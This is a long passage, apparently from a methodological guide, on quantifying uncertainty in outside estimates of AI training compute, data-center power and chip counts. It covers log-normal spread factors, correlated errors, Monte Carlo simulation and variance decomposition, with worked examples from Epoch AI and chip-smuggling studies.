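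Britton and colleagues show the problem with treating an estimate as the mean. Their "error factor" is the same as the spread factor here. Suppose an engineer estimates 50 failures per million hours and the analyst treats that figure as the mean. The median is then 40 with an error factor of 3 but 20 with an error factor of 9, so the component seems more reliable in the typical case only because the analyst knows less about it. Britton and colleagues recommend treating the figure as the median by default.

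The same thing would happen with training compute. If the observer fixed the mean at 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP and raised the spread factor from 2.8 to 9.1, the median would fall from 5.4 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could benefit from being harder to observe.

The mean is the right figure for adding up sites. Ten sites like the one in the example would have an expected total of 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP, while adding their medians gives 6.6 × 10^27. Within a single chain, multiplying the medians of log-normal links gives the median of the product, and multiplying the means of independent links gives its mean, but mixing medians and means gives neither.

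### Why the product is roughly log-normal, and when it isn't

When independent quantities are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, whatever the shapes of the distributions. The bell curve matters only for converting between a variance and a 90% interval. This conversion often works for a product even when the individual quantities aren't log-normal. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve as long as no single term dominates. The IPCC gives this as one reason to use the log-normal when an estimate multiplies many uncertain variables.

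The approximation is decent even with only five links. If the logarithm of each link were uniformly distributed and the five 90% ranges stayed the same, the spread factor of the product would be about 3.0 instead of 2.8. Similarly, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its analysts switched the price uncertainty for two kinds of AI chips from uniform and normal distributions to log-normal ones, and the medians and intervals hardly changed.

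The log-normal approximation is poor when one link is much wider than the rest, because the product then takes on that link's shape. For example, if the observer can't tell whether a run used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the central estimate is either 6.6 × 10^26 or about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two formats are equally likely and the observer knows every other link to within a factor of 1.1, the true value is almost certainly close to one of those two estimates, but a log-normal distribution would peak between them. With the much wider links of the running example, the two possibilities would merge into a single peak, and the log-normal would fit better.

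A hard limit, such as 100% for the share of the site used, can make the uncertainty too lopsided for a single spread factor to describe. For fractions like this, the IPCC suggests distributions with fixed ends, such as the uniform distribution. If every share from 0 to 100% were equally likely, the median would be 50% and the 90% interval would run from 5% to 95%. The lower end of that interval is a factor of 10 below the median, while the upper end is a factor of 1.9 above it.

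Applying the rule here gives a wrong answer. The logarithm of such a share has a standard deviation of 1, so the rule would raise the product's spread factor to 6.1 and put the upper end of the interval at 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If the observer knew that the run had used the whole site, the central estimate would be 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the other four links have a combined spread factor of 2.1, so the upper end would be 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Not knowing the share can't raise the upper end above that. An observer who thinks the share has a distribution like this has to find the interval by simulation.

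## What happens when errors share a cause?

The running example's spread factor of 2.8 assumes that the errors partly cancel. If one mistake shifts several links' estimates in the same direction, less of the error cancels and the interval should be wider.

The derivation in the previous section dropped the term 2ab because it averages to zero when two errors are independent. To calculate this term when they aren't, the observer needs the *correlation coefficient*, ρ, a measure of how closely two errors move together. It is 0 for independent errors, 1 for errors that always rise and fall together in fixed proportion, and −1 if one always falls in fixed proportion as the other rises. If half the variance of each error comes from a common cause and the other half is independent, ρ is 0.5.

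With a correlation for every pair of links, the rule becomes

**(ln k)² = sum of (ln kᵢ)² over all links + 2 × sum of ρᵢⱼ × ln kᵢ × ln kⱼ over all pairs**

Five links form ten pairs. If all ten have the same correlation, the calculation needs only two totals. The squares of the five logarithms add up to 1.06, as before, and the square of their sum is 2.19² = 4.80. Then

(ln k)² = (1 − ρ) × 1.06 + ρ × 4.80

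| Correlation of every pair | (ln k)² | Spread factor (k) | 90% interval for training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 2.8 | 2.4 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 5.5 | 1.2 × 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 | 4.80 | 8.9 | 7.4 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The last row matches the worst-case range from the previous section.

A correlation of 0.5 for all ten pairs is already a harsh assumption, because it is hard to think of one mistake that would affect the cooling estimate, the share of the site, the utilization and everything else. It is more likely that a single news article exaggerates a training run and makes the observer's figures for power, share and duration all too high. If those three links have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and the rest are independent, the spread factor is about 3.8. If only the two widest links, power and share, are correlated, it is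 3.2. An observer should therefore name a cause for each correlation before putting it into the formula, since using the same value for every pair can easily double the spread factor.

### Where shared errors come from

One assumption about the chip generation can affect several links. If the chips in the example are older than the observer thinks, compute per watt is lower and the developer is more likely to have trained with 16-bit numbers. Training with 16-bit numbers would reduce utilization relative to the 8-bit peak.

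A shared assumption can also link the errors in estimates for different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading AI developers. Epoch's analysts assume that chips go into service between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. For OpenAI, a longer delay means fewer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and more of its older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) at the end of 2025. This effect alone can change the fleet's compute per megawatt by a factor of between 0.83 and 1.16. The estimate for Anthropic uses OpenAI's ratio of Hoppers to Blackwells for its Nvidia chips. For Google and Meta, the delay determines how many of the chips they own are running. If the real delay was longer than assumed, all four estimates are too high, and the errors don't cancel when the estimates are added.

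The delay between servers arriving and going into use sometimes has an industry-wide cause. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after the servers arrived. An observer who assumed the usual delay for every site opening at that time would have made the same mistake at each one.

A single news source can also supply several inputs. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024 starts from two figures for Anthropic's cloud spending, $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Both come from the news outlet The Information. Epoch AI assumes each figure could be off by about 20% either way and gives the two errors a correlation of 0.5, presumably because a misunderstanding about what counts as cloud spending would affect both.

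That correlation makes the estimate of annual spending less certain but the estimate of its growth more certain. If spending grew smoothly, the annual rate at the end of 2024 was close to the geometric mean of the two figures, about $4 billion. The spread factor of that mean rises from 1.14 if the errors are independent to 1.17 if their correlation is 0.5. But the spread factor of the growth from one year to the next falls from 1.29 to 1.20, because dividing one figure by the other cancels the error they share.

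### Circular datasets

Epoch AI's data on AI data centers and its data on chip ownership partly depend on each other. Its analysts often infer the chips at a site from what the owner has been buying, but for some owners they use data center information to estimate chip holdings. According to Epoch AI's documentation of chip ownership, its estimate of SpaceXAI's holdings comes from the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 and an older site nearby, Colossus 1. The figures for Amazon also draw partly on an analysis of Amazon's data centers.

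Suppose an analyst misidentifies the chips at Colossus 2 and records the mistake in a dataset of the company's chip holdings. If a second analyst then uses those holdings to identify the chips at Colossus 2, the answer will match the first analyst's guess. The two datasets will seem to support each other, even though both rely on the same piece of evidence.

Epoch AI acknowledges the dependence and says it avoids circularity by using only the independent portions of the ownership data when it analyses data centers. It can do this because most ownership estimates don't start from buildings. Microsoft's, for example, comes from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates of Nvidia's biggest customers, and Microsoft's capital spending. For the Colossus sites, Epoch AI can rely on SpaceX's statements about its chips.

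The two datasets can still share errors after this precaution. The ownership estimates build on Epoch AI's estimates of total chip sales, so a mistake about which chips Nvidia sold in a given quarter can change both who owns what and which chips the analysts expect to find in a building. In the FAQ on its estimates for the chip supply chain, Epoch AI likewise warns that any error in the sales data "propagates downstream". (Several sources for the same quantity can also share errors, which limits how much a cross-check can add.)

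### Errors that offset each other

A common cause can also make an estimate more accurate than the rule for independent errors implies, if it pushes two links in opposite directions. This is why the running example treats compute per watt as one link.

The observer could have split that link into the number of chips and the speed per chip. In Epoch AI's figures, an H100 or H200 needs 1,453 W of IT power and counts as 1 H100-equivalent, while a GB200 needs 2,090 W per chip and counts as 2.53. With 200 MW of IT power, the possibilities are:

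| Chips at the site | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 137,600 | 1.00 H100-equivalents | 137,600 H100-equivalents |
| GB200 | 95,700 | 2.53 H100-equivalents | 242,100 H100-equivalents |

An observer who mistakes GB200s for H100s overestimates the number of chips by a factor of 1.44 and underestimates the speed per chip by a factor of 2.53. Because power is fixed, the two errors always occur together, and the observer underestimates total compute by a factor of 2.53 / 1.44 = 1.76. If the observer entered 1.44 and 2.53 as the spread factors of two independent links, the formula would combine them into 2.7. With a correlation of −1, it gives the correct 1.76. An observer who uses compute per watt directly doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

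Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales may contain two errors with a shared cause. Dividing revenue by assumed prices gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells sold outside China up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the numbers at 4 million and 3 million. Epoch AI says it may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers and too little to Blackwells. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is about 2% below Nvidia's. They cancel less well in computing capacity because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, the capacity estimate is about 7% too low. The assumed Blackwell price may instead have been too high, for example, which would not produce an offsetting error.

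When analysts divide a fixed total, the errors in the parts tend to offset each other. If Epoch AI assigns too many of Nvidia's chips to Amazon, it must assign too few to other owners, and the worldwide count doesn't change. How the errors combine is less clear for Google's fleet. Epoch AI draws the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently and gets a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents for the total. It calls this a simplification because the errors could be positively correlated through a mistake about Google's overall purchases, or negatively correlated because buying more of one chip may mean buying less of the other. If the errors were perfectly positively correlated, the interval would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million.

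In the running example, errors in compute per watt and duration may partly cancel. Suppose the observer thinks the site opened earlier than it did and uses the opening date as the start of the training run. The assumed run is then too long, but the assumed chips are too old and hence too slow. A correlation of −0.5 between the errors in these two links would reduce the spread factor of the product only from 2.8 to 2.6. Since the effect is small and the observer can't measure the correlation, it seems safer to leave it out.

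### Totals over many sites

Averaging should help an observer estimating the total for a country or company, because some sites will have less power than estimated and others more. How much it helps depends almost entirely on how much of the error is shared across sites.

For sums, the convenient measure is the *relative standard deviation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Epoch AI's cooling model has a log standard deviation of 0.262, which corresponds to a relative standard deviation of 27% for one site. For n equal sites with the same correlation between every pair, the relative standard deviation of the total is approximately

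27% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 20 sites and independent errors, the combined error is 27% divided by √20, or about 6%. If the errors are fully shared, it stays at 27%, the same as for a single site. If half the variance is shared, it is 19%, and 1,000 sites would be hardly better than 20 because adding sites doesn't reduce the shared half. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be difficult to detect in a small set of test cases, raises the combined error from 6% to 10%.

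Errors in the cooling model can be shared across sites because Epoch AI applies one regression to every site with a given type of cooling equipment. If operators generally run their equipment differently from what the regression implies, the estimates for all those sites will be wrong in the same direction. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause a shared error. When analysts used their cooling-tower model on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, and later learned that it had air-cooled condensers. That estimate was implausible enough to expose the mistake, but a smaller error of this kind could go unnoticed at every building with the same design.

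The model's test results can't establish whether its errors share a cause. Some estimates were too high and others too low, but Epoch AI tuned the model on the same cases, which tends to remove any average error from them. Tuning would not remove an error common to other sites.

Converting power to compute adds another shared error. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 at all its sites to account for computing equipment other than the AI servers, but in its model of OpenAI's fleet it gives the same factor a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35. If the right value is 1.25, every chip count inferred from IT power is nearly 10% too high.

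Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, address the same problem at a much larger scale by estimating the electricity required for a university's millions of AI requests. The energy per request varies enormously, but the relative effect of that variation on the annual total falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of requests. They write that uncertainty about which model answers the requests, or how efficiently it runs, "does not disappear as 1/√N".

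Their simulation therefore picks one of four possible model designs for each simulated institution and keeps it for all requests. They also tested their estimates of processing speed on 13 benchmark cases that they hadn't used for fitting. The errors had a log standard deviation of 0.463, equivalent to a spread factor of 2.1. The simulation draws one error from a distribution with this spread for each simulated group of users and applies it to everything the group does.

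For a university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan estimate a mean of 17.3 MWh a year under current use, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. At their average of 0.8 Wh per request, that is roughly 20 million requests. Even if the standard deviation for individual requests were ten times the average, it would make the total uncertain by only about 0.2%. Almost all of the interval's width comes from assumptions that apply to many requests at once, including how much people use AI.

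How much of an error remains in a total depends on what the total covers. An error about one model's speed affects every request that a university sends to that model. In a total over many universities that use different models, part of the error would average out. Similarly, an error about one company's building design affects that company's total more than a worldwide total.

### Ratios between sites

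For comparisons, shared errors are helpful. Suppose an observer wants to know how much larger one site is than another, and the power estimate for each has a spread factor of 1.54. For two equal spread factors, the correlation formula with a minus sign gives

ln k of the ratio = ln k × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the errors in two sites' estimates are independent, the ratio of the estimates has a spread factor of 1.84, which is larger than that of either estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is exactly as uncertain as each estimate. At 0.8, its spread factor is about 1.31.

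For example, say the observer estimates 200 MW for the site in the running example and 300 MW for another. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of the second site's power to the first's runs from 0.8 to 2.8, so the second site could be the smaller one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0. The observer can then be fairly confident that the second site is larger, even though each site's power is still uncertain.

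Comparing estimates works best when both sites have the same type of cooling equipment, or when the observer follows one site over time. If a new building has the same cooling units as an old one, counting the units gives the growth in cooling capacity almost exactly. Comparison works less well when analysts estimated one site from satellite images and the owner of the other published its number of chips, because the two estimates have few errors in common.

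OpenAI's disclosures about its computing capacity contain both shared and independent errors. It reported 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures are for IT power but allows a 10% chance that they describe whole facilities, in which case the true IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. If both figures use the same definition, misreading it hardly affects the estimated growth between them. But the rounding errors are independent, and each figure could be off by up to 50 MW, so the growth factor could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.5.

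Analysts can use this cancellation deliberately. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each big cloud company bought in 2024, but its total was well below Epoch AI's. Epoch AI used only the proportions between the companies and scaled them to a separate estimate of their combined purchases. If Omdia undercounted every company by the same factor, this scaling removes the undercount.

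### The sites nobody has counted

A worldwide total also needs an allowance for sites missing from the list. Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centers covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The missing share could therefore be from 21% to 70% of the total.

To get this estimate, Epoch AI compares the capacity of the sites it knows with the total computing capacity of all AI chips sold. Pilz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 and estimated that their dataset of AI supercomputers covered 10% to 20% of existing capacity. The number of chips sold is also uncertain, and most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the median. Those intervals rest mostly on assumed prices. A wrong price affects the estimate for every chip sold at that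 price, so adding more quarters of sales doesn't remove the error.

More accurate measurements of the known sites would do little to narrow the coverage interval. If an observer knew the exact capacity of 20 sites like the one in the running example, each with 200,000 H100-equivalents, the known total would be 4 million. If that is 46% of the world's capacity, the world has 8.7 million, but the 90% interval for coverage gives a range of 5.1 to 13.3 million. The unlisted capacity would then be between 1.1 and 9.3 million H100-equivalents.

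Finding three more sites of the same size would lower both ends of the remainder's range by 600,000, to 0.5 million and 8.7 million. But the range would be just as wide, because all of its width comes from uncertainty about how many chips exist in the world.

The change in coverage is easier to judge than its level. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites. The increase to 46% is very small compared with an interval of 30% to 79%, but if the method stayed the same, an error in the global total would distort both figures in much the same way.

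The missing sites are also unlikely to resemble the listed ones. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, other databases and satellite images, and expects some to be too obscure to find this way. Many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 MW, though together they could hold a significant amount of computing. An observer who scales up from the listed sites as if they were a random sample would therefore misjudge the rest, and measuring the listed sites again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

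## When is simulation needed, and how is it done?

The formula for combining spread factors works for a product of roughly log-normal links. Some uncertainties don't have that form. The share of a site can't exceed 100%, a press report may count chips in either of two ways, and the capacity of a mixed fleet is a sum rather than a product. *Monte Carlo simulation* handles all of these by trying out many random combinations of the inputs. For the running example, the procedure is:

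1. For each of the five links, draw a random number z from the standard bell curve and set the link to its central value × e^(σz), where σ is the link's log standard deviation.
2. Multiply the five values to get one possible value for training compute.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the results. The 500th from the bottom is the 5th percentile, the 9,500th is the 95th, and the one in the middle is the median.

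A single draw might combine 228 MW, 744 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 57% of the site, 36% utilization and 122 days, which gives 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP. With the five current ranges, simulation would only reproduce the formula's interval of 2.4 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, with some random noise. Simulation becomes useful when an input's distribution has a different shape.

### How many draws are enough?

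The noise is easy to estimate. For n draws, the typical error in the percentile at probability p is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) / (height of the probability curve at that percentile)

For the 5th percentile and 10,000 draws, the square root is 0.00218. On the logarithmic scale, the height of the curve is 0.103 / 0.626 = 0.165. The error is therefore about 0.013, so the lower end of the interval is accurate to about 1.3%. A hundred times as many draws would reduce the error to 0.13%.

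Doubts about the inputs matter far more. If the spread factor for the share of the site were 3 instead of 2, the lower end of the range would fall by 26%, to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the observer can't determine which factor is right by running more draws.

The number of draws doesn't determine the width of the interval either. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 simulations to estimate the yearly footprint of AI video generators. The 95th percentile was 2.4 times the 5th for electricity use, but 17.1 times the 5th for greenhouse gas emissions, because emissions also depend on how clean the electricity is.

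Very rare outcomes require more draws. If something happens once in 4,000 cases, 10,000 draws would contain only two or three examples on average, while a million would contain about 250, enough for a stable estimate.

### Shares that can't exceed 100%

In the running example, about 5% of the draws for the share of the site would exceed 100%. A simulation can discard and redraw these values, or set them to 100%. Epoch AI does something similar for the share of Meta's computing capacity that goes to its main AI laboratory. It draws from a log-normal distribution and limits the result to between 10% and 90%.

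Capping the shares at 100% makes little difference here. It lowers the upper end of the interval by about 4%, from 1.85 × 10^27 to 1.78 × 10^27 FLOP, and doesn't change the lower end.

The choice of curve matters much more. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the formula is misleading, but there happens to be an exact solution, which a simulation would approach as the number of draws grows:

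| Method, with every share equally likely | Lower end (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| Exact solution | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

The formula gets both ends of the interval wrong by about a factor of two. The correct interval runs from one-tenth of the median to three times the median.

This curve and the original log-normal both have a median share of 50%, and they give almost the same upper end for training compute. But the lower end is a quarter as high if every share is equally likely. An observer who reports only "about half the site" therefore doesn't give enough information to determine the lower end.

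### Errors with two possible values

Some mistakes either happen or don't, such as when Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to the wrong type of equipment at Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. A small adjustment to the spread factor can't represent such a mistake, because the analyst has used the wrong model.

Chip specifications cause similar problems. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia normally lists speeds "with sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip some of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The listed speed is twice the speed that applies to most uses. For the H100 it is 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, which Epoch AI halves to 1.979 × 10^15. An observer who forgets to halve the figure doubles the estimate of training compute. If the observer makes the same mistake for the H100 and the chip at the site, the number of H100-equivalents is still right, but the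 total in FLOP is twice what it should be.

"GB200" is ambiguous as well. Nvidia uses the name for a unit that contains two B200 chips, and the GB200 NVL72 server has 36 of these units, or 72 chips. But when industry sources report, for example, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 single B200s, according to Epoch AI. A power figure can sometimes show which meaning is intended. Epoch AI uses a figure of 1,833 W of server power per chip. At that rate, the 110,000 GB200 processors in the first cluster at Colossus 2 would need 202 MW if they are single chips and 403 MW if they are pairs. SpaceX gave a figure of about 210 MW, so it was almost certainly counting single chips.

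If nothing settles the matter, the observer can put a probability on each reading. Say there is a 20% chance that the chip speed in the running example includes sparsity, so that the true compute is half the estimate. An error of size ln 2 that occurs with probability 0.2 has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × (ln 2)² = 0.077. To add this to the formula, multiply it by 1.645²:

(ln k)² = 1.06 + 0.21 = 1.27, so k = 3.1

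The spread factor rises only from 2.8 to 3.1, and the centre moves down because the error can only go in one direction. With that shift, the formula gives an interval of 1.9 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The exact interval is 1.8 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, so a simulation would add little.

The approximation works because the other links are uncertain enough to make the two cases overlap. It fails for a narrower estimate, such as IT power alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the observer has misidentified the cooling equipment at the example site, which would make the 200 MW estimate three times too high. The formula would give a 90% interval of 90 to 358 MW, but the exact interval is 67 to 304 MW. A simulation can account for this by dividing the power by three with a probability of 10% in each draw.

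The lower end now depends heavily on that probability. It would be 110 MW if the probability were 4% instead of 10%. An observer who gives such an interval should therefore also state the two cases and their probabilities.

Epoch AI uses this kind of draw to model the 10% chance that OpenAI's power figures describe whole facilities. The resulting correction factor has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.05. The lower end is the median factor for the case where the figures do describe whole facilities. For Meta, the model includes a 25% chance that the company had no rented capacity in use at the end of 2025. The formula can't include that possibility because zero has no logarithm.

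### Drawing inputs that depend on each other

To give two links a correlation of ρ, draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from the bell curve. Use z₁ for one link and

ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between power and share, a draw in which power is one standard deviation too high, at 260 MW, has a share centred on 62% instead of 50%.

It is often clearer to simulate what causes the errors to be correlated. If the observer doesn't know the chip generation, the program can first draw a generation and then draw compute per watt, number format and utilization from ranges that suit that generation. These inputs then vary together, so no one has to guess a correlation.

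Within each repetition, an input must have the same value everywhere it appears. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 shows why. Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt and account for an estimated 35% to 70% of the power. The remaining chips provide about 977, so the average for the fleet is

share × 754 + (1 − share) × 977

If a program drew a new share for each of the two places, the parts would often add up to 75% or 125% of the fleet. Uncertainty about the share would then make the average uncertain by about 25% either way instead of 5%. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet, because typing the same random function into two cells produces two different numbers.

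The program must also add up the parts within each draw before it takes any percentiles. Coignion and colleagues point out that in the video study, the median emissions of the separate components add up to about 5% less than the median of the total.

When a simulation adds up many similar items, the uncertainty in the total depends on how much of their error is shared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China, partly by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024, the range for a vendor's yearly sales is mostly 204 to 12,000 chips. If the simulation drew one figure and applied it to every vendor, total sales would be uncertain by a factor of 7.7 each way at 95% confidence, even if the number of vendors were known. If it drew a separate, independent figure for each of 75 vendors, the total would be uncertain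 by only about a third.

Epoch AI considers the first result unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow, so its model combines a random factor for the whole market with individual variation. The model also splits 2025 into three periods because the US government restricted an additional chip for part of the year. It applies the same random factor, with a spread factor of 2.3, to all three periods. Drawing a separate factor for each period would have made the 2025 total look more certain than the 2024 total only because the analysts had divided the year.

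### A simulation of chip smuggling

IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, includes a simulation simple enough to check by hand. In one scenario, buyers linked to China set up real cloud companies in other countries as fronts. These companies order chips in bulk and send most of them on to China. The simulation estimates how many Nvidia chips would arrive in 2025:

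| Input | Central value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Front companies operating at a time | 2 | 0.4 to 14 |
| Chips each one buys per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 |
| Share sent to China | 80% | 40% to 99% |
| Share lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% |

IAPS bases its ranges mostly on judgements about what would attract attention. For example, it sets the upper limit on purchases in the belief that smugglers would avoid orders large enough to make the news. For the share of chips lost on the way, it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%.

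The simulation gives a median of 14,000 chips, with a 95% interval of 900 to 210,000. The formula gives almost the same answer. The interval for the number of fronts extends a factor of 5.9 either side of its geometric mean, and the one for purchases a factor of 7.7. Combining these as independent errors gives a factor of 15, or an interval of 930 to 210,000 chips. The two methods agree because the two inputs with natural limits have ranges too narrow to matter. For the same reason, the simulated interval is nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Its lower end is a factor of 15.6 below the median, and its upper end is a factor of 15 above it.

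One of the researchers later co-wrote *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that builds on the earlier work. The paper's simulated results range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

Running the IAPS simulation 10 million times would determine the lower end of its interval, 900 chips, to within about 0.1%, or roughly one chip. But a different assumption about the correlation between the two widest inputs could move that lower end by about a factor of two. Many runs make the calculation of what the assumptions imply more accurate, but they aren't evidence for the assumptions. CNAS acknowledges that the analysis "inevitably involves many subjective assessments" and treats the results mainly as an indication that large-scale smuggling is plausible. IAPS also warns that its intervals don't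 account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

The match with the formula implies that the simulation treats the number of fronts and the size of their orders as independent. Smugglers with many fronts might keep each order small to avoid notice, which would make the correlation negative. Weak enforcement would allow more fronts and larger orders, which would make it positive. Keeping the median at 14,000 and using only the two wide inputs, the formula gives:

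| Correlation | 95% interval for chips smuggled |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2,000 to 96,000 |
| 0 | 930 to 210,000 |
| 0.5 | 510 to 390,000 |

When nobody can measure a correlation, a table like this represents the uncertainty more honestly than a single interval. The same approach helps with ranges based on judgement, such as Epoch AI's range of 33% to 80% for the main AI laboratory's share of Meta's computing capacity, which Epoch AI describes as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so an analyst can rerun the simulation with wider ones and report both results.

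Later estimates suggest that the early smuggling ranges were too narrow or their central values too low. IAPS expected 5,500 chips to be smuggled in 2025 across all routes, assuming that China-linked buyers made a serious attempt, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for the same year has a median of 280,000, which is above the top of the IAPS interval, and a 90% interval of 110,000 to 751,000.

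The newer figure also comes from a simulation based on judgement, so that isn't a clean test. One of the simulation's main inputs is the proportion of diverted chips that journalists and investigators have detected. Epoch AI puts this at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90% interval as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

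## Which steps account for most of the uncertainty?

Suppose the observer of the example site can afford to investigate one more link. The best choice depends on how much each link contributes to the final interval. For independent errors, the formula for combining spread factors already contains the answer, because it adds up one squared logarithm for each link. The *variance share* of a link is its part of that sum:

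**variance share = (ln k of the link)² / sum of (ln k)² over all links**

For the share of the site used, this is 0.480 / 1.06, or 45%. The last two columns below show how the spread factor for training compute, currently 2.8, would change if the observer halved a link's error on the logarithmic scale or removed it.

| Link | Variance share | Total factor if this error is halved | Total factor if this error is zero |
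|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site used | 45% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| IT power | 18% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Compute per watt | 15% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Duration | 15% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Utilization | 6% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

(The variance shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

Halving an error on the logarithmic scale means taking the square root of its spread factor. To halve the error in the share of the site, the observer would have to establish that the run used between 35% and 71% of the capacity, rather than between 25% and 100%. To halve the error in IT power, the observer would have to narrow the range from 130–308 MW to 161–248 MW. The IT power improvement hardly changes the result, although it sounds comparable to the first.

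Each step's contribution to the variance depends on the square of the logarithm of its spread factor. That logarithm is 1.6 times as large for the share of the site as for IT power, so the contribution is 2.6 times as large. An observer who knew the power, the chips, the utilization and the dates exactly would still have an uncertainty of a factor of 2. Learning only the share of the site would bring the total down to a factor of 2.1, which is nearly as large a reduction as learning the other four together.

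For small improvements, reducing a link's log error by 10% reduces the total log error by 10% times that link's variance share, so the total log error falls by 4.5% for the share of the site and 0.6% for utilization. The variance shares change as the evidence improves. Once the observer has halved the error in the share of the site, that link accounts for only 17% of the remaining variance, and IT power becomes the largest source at 27%. Halving the error in IT power as well would then lower the total from 2.3 to 2.1.

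The ranking depends on the ranges assumed for each link. If the judged ranges for compute per watt and duration were really 50% intervals, those two links would each account for 36% of the variance, and the share of the site for 18%. If instead every share of the site from 0 to 100% were equally likely, that link would account for 82%. IT power, the link that analysts have studied most carefully from outside, contributes less than a fifth of the variance in all of these versions.

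Variance shares also assume that the errors are independent. If IT power and the share of the site have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance term contributes 22% of the total variance, and there is no natural way to divide it between them. The observer can still use simulation to find how much the interval narrows when one step keeps the same value in every draw.

### A published decomposition

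Published variance shares can look like findings even when they mostly reflect assumptions put into the estimate. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that training 5,227 popular models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 24,000. For each model, the paper multiplies training compute by a factor for hardware and data center efficiency and by the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid. It attributes 66% of the variance to training compute, 27% to hardware and 7% to the grid.

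To get these shares, Wang and colleagues assumed errors of ±30% for compute, ±20% for hardware and ±10% for the grid, and ran a simulation with 1,000 draws per factor. Squaring 30, 20 and 10 and dividing each square by their sum gives 64%, 29% and 7%. These figures are within two percentage points of the published shares, and calculating them requires no data on any model. Because Wang and colleagues chose the three error sizes beforehand, the decomposition can't support their conclusion that the uncertainty comes mainly from missing information about the models rather than from limitations of their method.

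Elsewhere in the paper they give different error ranges, which depend on how well a developer documented the model. Where the training compute is known, its error is only 5% to 15%, while for models with little more than a parameter count it is 60% to 80%. Combining the midpoints of these ranges with the midpoints of the ranges for the other factors gives quite different results:

| Source of error | Published shares | Compute known | Compute inferred from model size |
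|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 66% | 11% | 86% |
| Hardware and running time | 27% | 64% | 10% |
| Electricity grid | 7% | 25% | 4% |

Under the paper's weights, the poorly documented models produce only 7% of the emissions. Compute is probably not the main source of error for the models that produce the other 93%.

In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues hid part of the documentation for well-documented models, estimated the emissions again, and compared the results with the better-documented values. When they kept the compute, chip type and grid factor, the median error was still 57%. When they also hid the compute, it rose to 99%. An assumed hardware error of ±20% therefore looks much too small, although part of the 57% comes from the statistical formula that filled the gaps.

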